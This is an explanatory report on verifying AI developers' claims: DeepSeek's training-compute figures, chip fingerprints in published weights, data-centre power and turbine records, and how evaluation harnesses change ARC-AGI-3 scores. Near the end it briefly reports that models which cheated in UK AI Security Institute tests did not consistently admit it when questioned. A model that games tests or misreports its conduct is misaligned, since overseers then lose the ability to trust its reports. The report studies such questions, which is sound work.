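| Total cost | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2,664,000 chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. Spread over 2,048 chips, that is about 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months. These figures are consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong.

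A more demanding check uses a standard estimate of training compute, C = 6ND, where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and this takes about 4 more. For V3:

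C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by 2,664,000 chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, gives an average of about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training, so utilisation was about 35 percent. Some shortfall is normal, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

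However, DeepSeek did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but lets the chip run up to twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit maximum, utilisation was about 17 percent. Because DeepSeek mixed the two kinds of arithmetic, the appropriate maximum lies between their two maximum speeds. The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, so the chips worked somewhat faster than 340 trillion FLOP per second.

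### What the agreement can and cannot rule out

This check could have exposed some false figures. A claim of fewer than about 460,000 chip-hours, for example, would have required the chips to run faster than their 8-bit maximum. The check also exposes the common mistake of putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula. That gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold, but 2,048 H800s would have needed more than five months at their 8-bit maximum to do that much arithmetic.

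Other false figures would easily pass the utilisation check. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens for 5.3 million chip-hours and halved both numbers in its report, the calculated utilisation would still be 35 percent.

DeepSeek published V3's weights, the file that holds its parameters, so anyone can download the model and count them. Outsiders can't count the other two inputs, tokens and hours, in the same way.

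Erben and colleagues call 6ND the parameter-based approach. Their hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by their running time, maximum speed and utilisation. They list agreement between the two as one way to verify a declared figure. For V3, both sets of numbers come from DeepSeek, so the comparison is like checking a British company's survey answer against its own tax claim. The check would be much stronger if the chip-hours came from a cloud provider's bill, but DeepSeek describes the 2,048 chips as its own cluster, so there may be no such bill.

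An outside calculation can be less independent than it looks. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, estimates that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The estimate uses DeepSeek's own parameter and token counts and assumes 35 percent utilisation, the same rate that DeepSeek's figures imply. For a 54-day run, the calculation therefore has to give about 2,000 chips.

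### What the $5.6 million left out

The headline cost of $5.576 million is 2,788,000 chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At $3, it would be about $8.4 million. DeepSeek states in its report that the headline cost covers only V3's official training run and excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on designs, methods and data.

The total therefore leaves out any failed attempts before the official run. It also leaves out the purchase of the chips and staff salaries. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier point during the official run, so the total should contain little wasted work.

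The $6 million figure also excludes the compute used to train R1. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to transfer reasoning ability to V3, a technique called distillation. Because of this exclusion, Casper and colleagues, who published proposals for counting compute in 2025, use V3 as their main example of how a narrow count can hide large costs.

Large enough omissions would put V3 above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At V3's training speed, reaching that threshold would take about 8.1 million chip-hours, so DeepSeek's count would have to omit about 5.3 million, or three and a half months' work for the same 2,048 chips. That is possible if R1 and every experiment are included, but DeepSeek's report contains no figure for either.

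### Rules for counting compute

Whether these omissions are errors depends on the rule for counting compute. Casper and colleagues compare their proposal with two earlier guides, one from the Frontier Model Forum and the other the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines. The Forum is an association of large AI companies.

The rules differ most on teacher models. Both Casper and colleagues and the Commission's draft would count the compute used to train R1, but the Frontier Model Forum's guide would not. Under the guide, a developer could train a large model, use it to train a smaller one with little compute, and report only the compute used in the second step.

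Casper and colleagues would also count abandoned branches of a project and calculations that the chips repeat. They criticise earlier recommendations to exclude these, because a developer could then decide for itself what counts as a separate project or a discarded attempt. But they accept that basic research is a grey area, since one experiment may benefit many later models.

Casper and colleagues would exclude from the compute count any work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to skip safety tests. They would also exclude the compute behind free, openly available models and data. That exemption needs a limit, because a developer could release a half-finished model, continue training it and report only the continuation. They suggest still counting the compute behind anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within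 six months.

Erben and colleagues recommend a different definition, which counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a model in use, unless a specific exclusion applies. An experiment that taught the engineers something but changed nothing in the final model would be harder to include under this definition.

The two methods also treat repeated work differently. Chips sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. The extra work takes time, so it adds to the chip-hours, but 6ND leaves it out. 6ND therefore suits a rule that excludes repeated arithmetic, but counting that arithmetic requires records from the hardware.

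### How many chips, and which ones

The figure of 2,048 chips covers only the cluster that trained V3, not all the chips DeepSeek could use. Suppose a company owned 10,000 chips and truthfully reported a 54-day run on 2,048 of them. The other 7,952 could do the same amount of work in two weeks, and the report would not show it. A large stock of chips would therefore make more unreported work possible, but it would not prove that the V3 figures are false.

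DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment firm that had bought chips for years before V3. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer spent about $180 million on two data centres, when only four other companies in China had as many chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both firms, said in a 2023 interview that High-Flyer had gone from one chip at the start to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. These numbers are self-reported, as is DeepSeek's published training compute.

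The type of chip matters because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with those rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware, the H800 resembles the more powerful H100 but has slower connections between chips (400 instead of 900 gigabytes per second) and slower high-precision 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific work uses. Training V3 did not depend on 64-bit arithmetic, so the utilisation calculation would be the same whether DeepSeek had used H800s or H100s.

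V3's design is some evidence that DeepSeek trained it on H800s, as reported. DeepSeek's engineers avoided a common way of dividing a model among chips during training because it works poorly over the H800's slower connections. A company that secretly had H100s would have had less reason to do this. The account still comes from DeepSeek, although redesigning a training system would be a lot of work just to support a false story.

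### Allegations about newer chips

Later accusations concern Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100 and H800. The United States bars their export to China.

In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its next model with thousands of chips that had been dismantled abroad and brought into China. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), DeepSeek did not respond to the report, while Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it. Nvidia has an interest in the matter because stricter export controls would reduce its sales.

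Early in 2026 an unnamed senior Trump administration official said, according to Deccan Herald, that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official said the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that could reveal the chips' use. The government may have had good intelligence, but Unemployment Labs note that neither officials nor the press published technical evidence for these claims.

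If DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, it could have done so without smuggling them, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, often in South-East Asia. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, points out that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A customer in Shenzhen can use a chip in Malaysia that never appears in Chinese import records.

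### Customs and court records

Documents do show that restricted chips have reached China. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, traced them through Chinese government records, trade data and company data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

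The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held about 440 chips, less than a quarter of the number used to train V3. C4ADS could count only the shipments it recognised, so the true number is probably higher. Neither total shows whether DeepSeek received any of the chips.

US prosecutors have pursued larger amounts. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four federal cases since 2025 involving shell companies, false paperwork and chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Evidence from such a case can show that chips went to China but not who used them.

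The false paperwork makes it harder to link trade records to a developer. The exporter fills in the customs declaration, and a smuggler has a motive to name the wrong buyer, so a missed match may be the result of deliberate falsification.

### Traces in the published weights

The strongest evidence about DeepSeek's newer chips comes from its models. Before training, a computer fills the model with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. These numbers also depend on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores, and traces of them survive training. Unemployment Labs recovered these traces from published weights and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work for ones that reproduced them.

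V3 matches Hopper, the chip generation that includes both the H800 and the H100. This match agrees with DeepSeek's account but cannot show which of the two chips DeepSeek used. V3's successors, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, released in April 2026, match two versions of Blackwell, one with 148 cores and the other with 152.

With so many combinations, some unrelated numbers will seem to match, as happened in the search for noncitizen voters. Unemployment Labs therefore calculated how strong the best accidental match should be, and got about 8 sigma (standard deviations above ordinary random variation). For each of the six Chinese models they link to Blackwell, including both V4 models, the strongest evidence reached at least 49 sigma. They also reproduced the V4-Flash match on real Blackwell chips.

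Unemployment Labs also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. A method that was wrong 12 percent of the time would still get all 24 right about one time in twenty, so this test alone would not establish a low error rate. But the individual matches were strong, which makes an error rate as high as 12 percent unlikely.

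Although DeepSeek supplied the weights, it did not choose the pattern in them as a statement about its chips, so the pattern is more independent evidence than anything in a technical report. The pattern shows which kind of chip generated the starting values. Unemployment Labs infer from this, without claiming proof, that the same kind was also used for training. The pattern does not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. The official's statement about Blackwell is therefore probably right, but the report of smuggling remains unconfirmed.

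Now that the method is public, a developer who wants to hide its hardware could generate the starting values on a different chip.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed since V3

DeepSeek disclosed less about V4. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report gives parameters and tokens, but its accounts of infrastructure and pre-training contain no chip-hours and do not name the chips used for training. Outsiders can still use 6ND:

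| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

Without chip-hours, nobody can calculate utilisation or check whether these figures fit the hardware. Unemployment Labs' best estimate is that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, within a full range of 750 to 6,000.

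The estimate for V4-Pro is only 3 percent below the European threshold of 10^25, so whether the model reaches it could depend on the counting rules. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used them to teach the final model. The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 excludes this work, which would need to equal only about 3 percent of pre-training to bring the total to the threshold. The comparable stage for V3 took 0.2 percent of its pre-training hours, but V4's was more elaborate. V4's training also became unstable at times, and DeepSeek returned to an earlier point and repeated some steps. DeepSeek considers the extra work negligible, but even a small amount could matter when the estimate is this close to the threshold.

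News about Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, has added to the confusion about V4. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, Hugging Face's study of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, notes that the press has widely reported DeepSeek training on Ascend chips, but that DeepSeek has not disclosed this in its documents. The V4 report mentions Ascend as one of two kinds of chip on which DeepSeek tested a method for speeding up calculations, which does not mean that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend.

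Other reports concern work done after a model's initial training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes a team that, according to the Shenzhen government, used about 1,000 Ascend chips to further train V4-Pro, which DeepSeek had already trained. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend chips. Running a finished model takes different software from training one, so the code is evidence only about deployment.

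DeepSeek may use Huawei's Ascend chips for the main training of its next model, V5. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) attributes this to a Chinese financial newspaper, which cited several people in the industry. The training could take place in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026).

If that happens, US export records will not cover the chips, and the traces in the weights may be less informative. The Chinese company Meituan reports training LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia pattern in the model's weights, which is consistent with Meituan's report but does not identify the chips.

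## Data-centre power and chip records as a check on compute claims

Traces in a published model's weights can identify the kind of chip a developer used, but not how many chips it used or for how long. More can be measured at the data centre. The largest AI data centres need as much electricity as a big city, and nearly all of it turns into heat, which takes rows of cooling equipment to remove. Other organisations also keep records of the permits, power supply and large number of chips a developer needs.

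| Record | Who creates it | Where the content comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | State or local regulator | The company's application | Generators and turbines the company may run |
| Building permit | Local government | The company's application | Planned buildings and equipment |
| Grid connection filing | Utility or grid operator | The company's request and the utility's decision | Power requested or connected |
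| Electricity meter | Utility | The utility's readings | Energy drawn from the grid |
| Satellite or aerial image | Satellite, aircraft or drone operator | The camera | Buildings and equipment on the site |
| Thermal image | Aircraft or drone operator | The camera | Which machines are hot, and so running |
| Chip maker's accounts | Chip maker | Its own sales | Revenue from chips, not where they are |
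| EU data-centre energy database | European Commission | Reports by data-centre operators | Each site's yearly energy use |
| US survey of electricity sales | Energy Information Administration | Reports by utilities | Sales to broad classes of customer |

Data centres usually need air permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. The company fills in the application, so the permit is not an independent record. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks large AI data centres, the generators can often carry a site's full peak load, so their combined capacity gives a rough idea of its power demand. At some sites, including more and more of the largest, the generators can carry much less than the peak load, and an estimate based on the permit alone would be too low.

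Meter readings would be better evidence than records of installed equipment, because they show how much energy was used. But utilities rarely publish readings for a single customer, and their meters don't measure power that a company generates for itself.

The official surveys are hard to link to a particular site. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report each year on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, meaning power for computing equipment rather than cooling or lighting. The operators supply the figures themselves, and the public part of the database gives only totals. In the US survey, utilities supply the figures, but the totals for commercial or industrial customers include data centres without listing them separately.

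### Counting turbines in Memphis

A dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how far a permit can differ from the equipment on site. In June 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced a data centre there, later called Colossus 1. Local utilities could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. That August, Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that the turbines were running without an air permit.

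The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) represents opponents of the turbines. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives these counts for 2025:

| Date | Source | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| January | xAI's permit application | 15 |
| 9 April | Aerial photographs | 35 on the site |
| Days later | Memphis mayor Paul Young | 15 running |
| 24 April | Thermal images | More than 30 running |
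| 2 July | County permit | 15 |

Up to two weeks separate the mayor's statement from the thermal images, so xAI could in principle have started another 15 turbines in between. SELC is also a party to the dispute. But other people can check the thermal images by counting the hot machines, and they cannot check the mayor's statement that way.

The difference in turbine counts matters to anyone estimating compute. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* reports SELC's estimate that the turbines could generate 422 megawatts, or about 12 each. At that rate, 15 turbines would supply about 180 megawatts and 30 about 360. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power that spring at 278 megawatts. An analyst who relied on the count of 15 would have concluded that many of the chips stood idle, unless the grid was supplying the rest.

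Images cannot show whether xAI needed permits for the turbines. In E&E News' *‘How come I can’t breathe?’*, xAI's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, argued that the turbines were temporary and needed no federal permit. Officials cited an exemption of up to 364 days. SELC's lawyer Patrick Anderson replied that no such exemption covered turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that when SELC threatened to sue in June 2025, xAI answered that the units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws". According to ProPublica, the county health department also disagrees with SELC that the turbines broke the law. SELC says that xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the threat and that a county board later dismissed the appeals as moot.

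In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes this as a restatement of decades-old policy. By then xAI had placed 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from its second data centre, Colossus 2. Floodlight, a news organisation not involved in the litigation, filmed the turbines at both sites with a thermal camera in late January. Earthjustice, another group of lawyers opposing xAI, uses the footage in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* as evidence that unpermitted turbines were still running in Southaven nearly two weeks after the agency's statement.

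Mississippi approved 41 turbines for Southaven in March, but the site had 57 by mid-May, according to court filings cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. A count based only on the permit would have been at least 16 too low.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over the Southaven turbines in April. xAI replied that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and the US Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side, as Mississippi Today reported in *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). On 30 October the court refused to dismiss the case and upheld the NAACP's standing, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. The judge also ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss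 NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI combines these records because each has gaps. It finds sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. It then looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A series of images shows when builders cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the equipment.

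If the group doesn't know which chips a site holds, it starts from the cooling. It counts the units and, in images sharp enough to show details of 30 centimetres, the fans on each one. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the capacity of a unit of that type and size:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling must also remove. At Google's data centre in Omaha, for example, the group counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

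If the chips are known, a second formula is more reliable:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The group can also reverse the calculation to estimate the number of chips from power, but it then has to guess the type of chip from what the company probably owned about three months earlier. To estimate a site's total electricity demand, it multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

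Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 500 megawatts, the true value should therefore usually be between about 360 and 700 megawatts. When the group compared its cooling model with reference figures, such as chip counts, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. The model is probably less accurate than that range suggests, because the group had adjusted it using the same reference figures. Product specifications suggest that the error could reach a factor of two.

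Misreading an image can cause larger errors than the model does. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the group mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no visible cooling fans, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the estimates harder for others to repeat.

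The estimates also change as evidence arrives. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the group cut its figure for a Huawei site at Horinger from 184 to 170 megawatts, and its count of the site's main chip from 118,000 to 104,700.

Several sources can narrow the range. For the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, the group had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some came from direct reports of the site's capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. But if several such reports go back to one company statement, their agreement adds little.

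The list of sites has a large coverage error. To measure it, the group divides the total compute at the sites it tracks by its separate estimate for all AI chips sold. On 3 December 2026 the result was 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, so more than half of the world's AI compute is probably at sites the group has not yet listed.

### Where the 946 megawatts come from

According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with 946 megawatts of IT power, but by November a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts.

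The figure of 946 looks like an outside measurement, but it comes mainly from the owner. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and described the site in the prospectus for its sale of shares. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the numbers:

| Running by | Chips added | Server power added, per SpaceX | Epoch AI's total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW |
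| April 2026 | 110,000 | 220 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | 220,000 | 400 MW | 946 MW |

SpaceX's three power figures add up to 830 megawatts, and multiplying that by 1.14 gives 946 megawatts. The prospectus presented the last 220,000 chips as the next phase of expansion. Epoch AI concluded that SpaceX had completed that phase by mid-June, because by then the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and the turbines about 900.

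The images are therefore a useful independent check on the company's figure, because a site half the size would not need that much cooling. But they can't show what is inside the building, so they would look the same if SpaceX had installed all the cooling and only half of the last batch of chips.

A company selling shares has a reason to look large, although US securities law makes it liable for false statements in a prospectus. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, gives 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and 2 together on 31 March 2026. Outside estimates for the two sites total 830 megawatts in early April, but they include an added 14 percent for other equipment, which SpaceX's definition excludes. Without that addition, they total about 730 megawatts, so SpaceX's figure is more than a third higher.

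SpaceX's figure is the total power its installed chips can draw, which the company states is not actual consumption. The outside estimate counts only chips that appear to be running. The two figures could both be right if SpaceX had already installed part of the next batch by the end of March.

### The most a site can compute

An estimate of a site's chips leads to a limit on its training compute:

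Compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose that each chip at Colossus 2 accounts for 1.8 kilowatts of IT power and can do 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, that utilisation is 35 percent, and that a training run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The 946 megawatts would power about 526,000 chips, and the total would be:

526,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP

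That is about 1,100 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. But neither chip figure matches the site. The 440,000 chips in the prospectus work out at 2.15 kilowatts each. Epoch AI puts the site's peak speed at 2.20 × 10^21 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. The assumed 2.5 × 10^15 is the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit. Correcting the power per chip lowers the total, and correcting the speed raises it by more:

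| Assumptions | Chips | FLOP per second per chip | Utilisation | Total in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 526,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 35% | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| Chips from the prospectus, 16-bit | 440,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 35% | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| Same chips, 8-bit | 440,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 35% | 6.0 × 10^27 |
| Same, with V3's 8-bit utilisation | 440,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 17% | 2.9 × 10^27 |
| Same, with no time lost | 440,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 100% | 1.7 × 10^28 |

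Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs. The 35 and 17 percent figures are V3's 16-bit and 8-bit rates, and xAI's engineers may do better or worse on different chips. A calculation that uses a typical utilisation therefore gives a plausible total, not an upper limit. Only the last row gives an upper limit, and it would be higher if xAI trained partly in 4-bit arithmetic, which these chips do faster than 8-bit.

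That ceiling also depends on the company's own chip count. An analyst can avoid this by starting from the 850 megawatts that the cooling equipment could support and adding the usual margin of 1.4. This allows for up to 553,000 chips and gives a ceiling of about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days.

If SpaceX announced that it had trained a model at Colossus 2 with 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days of 8-bit arithmetic, the physical evidence would contradict the claim. A claim of 10^28 FLOP would be harder to judge, because it would require 58 percent utilisation of 440,000 chips, which is high but not impossible. The same test works for a developer that reports only parameters and tokens, since the 6ND formula converts them into compute.

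The most compute a training run could have used depends on its length as much as on the number of chips. Colossus 2 opened in October 2025 and grew in stages. If it had trained one model continuously until mid-September 2026 at 35 percent utilisation, it would have done about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. Outsiders can set a tighter limit only if the developer states when the training run began and ended.

### Claims that are too small

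The ceiling is useful for detecting developers that exaggerate their compute, perhaps to impress investors, but nearly useless for detecting those that understate it to avoid regulation. At 35 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 3.6 hours and California's 10^26 in a day and a half. If its owner reported that a model had stayed below either threshold, the site's size could not be used to disprove the claim.

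Power records could confirm a developer's report that it stayed below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the developer had very little computing power. At the same speed and utilisation, 735 of these chips would reach the threshold in 90 days and need about 1.6 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the list of large data centres generally starts at about 100 megawatts, roughly sixty times as much, so it would usually leave out a site this small. The EU's energy database would include the site if it were in Europe, but a researcher could not identify it from the published totals.

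Data on a site's actual power consumption would reveal more than its capacity, because an outsider with meter readings could tell whether it had run at full power for three months or stood half empty. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose power meters inside data centres to check that the compute a developer declares adds up to the expected total. They regard satellite images as only a supplement to such measurements. They also list unsolved problems, including how to predict the power a given computation should use.

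Even a perfect power meter would not show what computation the chips were running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers it difficult to identify a chip's work from its power consumption if the operator is trying to hide it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then measure the power consumption of a known computation.

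### Shared, rented and scattered chips

Analysts also have to assign a data centre's compute to the right developer, and the owner's name is an unreliable linkage key. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the site's compute. Linking the site to SpaceX's models after that date would produce a false match.

The rental produced a second count of the chips. Anthropic, a customer with a reason to check what it was paying for, announced more than 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts. Earlier reports, including Musk's, added up to 230,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates 340 megawatts. The three accounts are compatible, though Anthropic may have repeated what SpaceX told it.

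Colossus 2 is harder to assign because several companies use it at once. Epoch AI lists its users as SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. A passage of the prospectus quoted in Willison (2026) describes SpaceX training its Grok 5 model there while renting capacity at both sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. If Grok 5 had half of the chips at Colossus 2, the 90-day total at 35 percent utilisation would fall from 6.0 × 10^27 to 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP. The rent can't be used to work out how the chips are divided, because it would pay for about 570,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour but half as many at $6.

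Each company also divides its share between training, experiments and answering users' questions. That division can change from day to day without any change visible in satellite images.

Developers can also combine chips from several places. A claim too large for Colossus 2 alone could still be true if SpaceX had trained the model at both sites or rented more capacity elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work together as one, and they note that secret data centres may be hard to find. They would therefore rather track chips from the factory onwards, since few companies make them. They warn that inspectors might have to monitor groups as small as about 5,000 chips. With chips like those at Colossus 2, such a group would need about 11 megawatts and could exceed the European threshold in two weeks.

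## Safety evaluation results and who can repeat them

Even a complete record of a data centre's chips and power would not show how a model behaved in a safety test. The earlier checks relied on records kept for other purposes, such as collecting tax or billing for electricity. No tax office, border agency or utility needs to know how often a model breaks its instructions, so none of them records it. An evaluation result exists only if someone runs the test, usually the developer.

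An outsider can rerun the test or read the developer's logs of the original runs. Asking the model what it did would be easier, but its answer would be another self-report. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models that had tried to cheat in its tests, they did not consistently admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

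### One model with two correct scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100 percent and 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores, and both are accurate. ARC-AGI-3 measures ability, not safety, but a safety test can produce two correct scores in the same way.

The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes the two versions in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and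 the adapter to see how well each model does with the features its developer designed for it.

| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness. Claude's 97.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that lists one score per model but not the harness used. The table's scores for the other three models match their adapter results, so Claude's is probably an adapter result too.

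That table makes the models appear to have improved faster than they did. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8 percent in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in September, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. With the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7 percent.

Developers also let users choose how much reasoning a model does before it acts. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting. An outsider who repeated the test at low effort with the standard harness could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had made up its score of 99.9 percent.

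### Comparing developers' results with outside tests

For an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both OpenAI and ARC Prize produced figures. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* gives the company's results, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets them against the official score:

| Tester | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Standard harness | 7.8% |
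| OpenAI, on the public games | Standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, on the public games | Reasoning kept, long conversations condensed | 38.3% |

OpenAI's two runs used the same games, so the change of setup explains the rise from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The gap between 7.8 and 13.3 percent probably comes from the difference in games, because ARC Prize takes its official scores from a set it does not fully publish. Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2 percent and OpenAI's 38.3 percent come from different games and setups, so comparing them cannot show which model is better.

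ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features. If it had, the standard test was less neutral than the word "standard" implies. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

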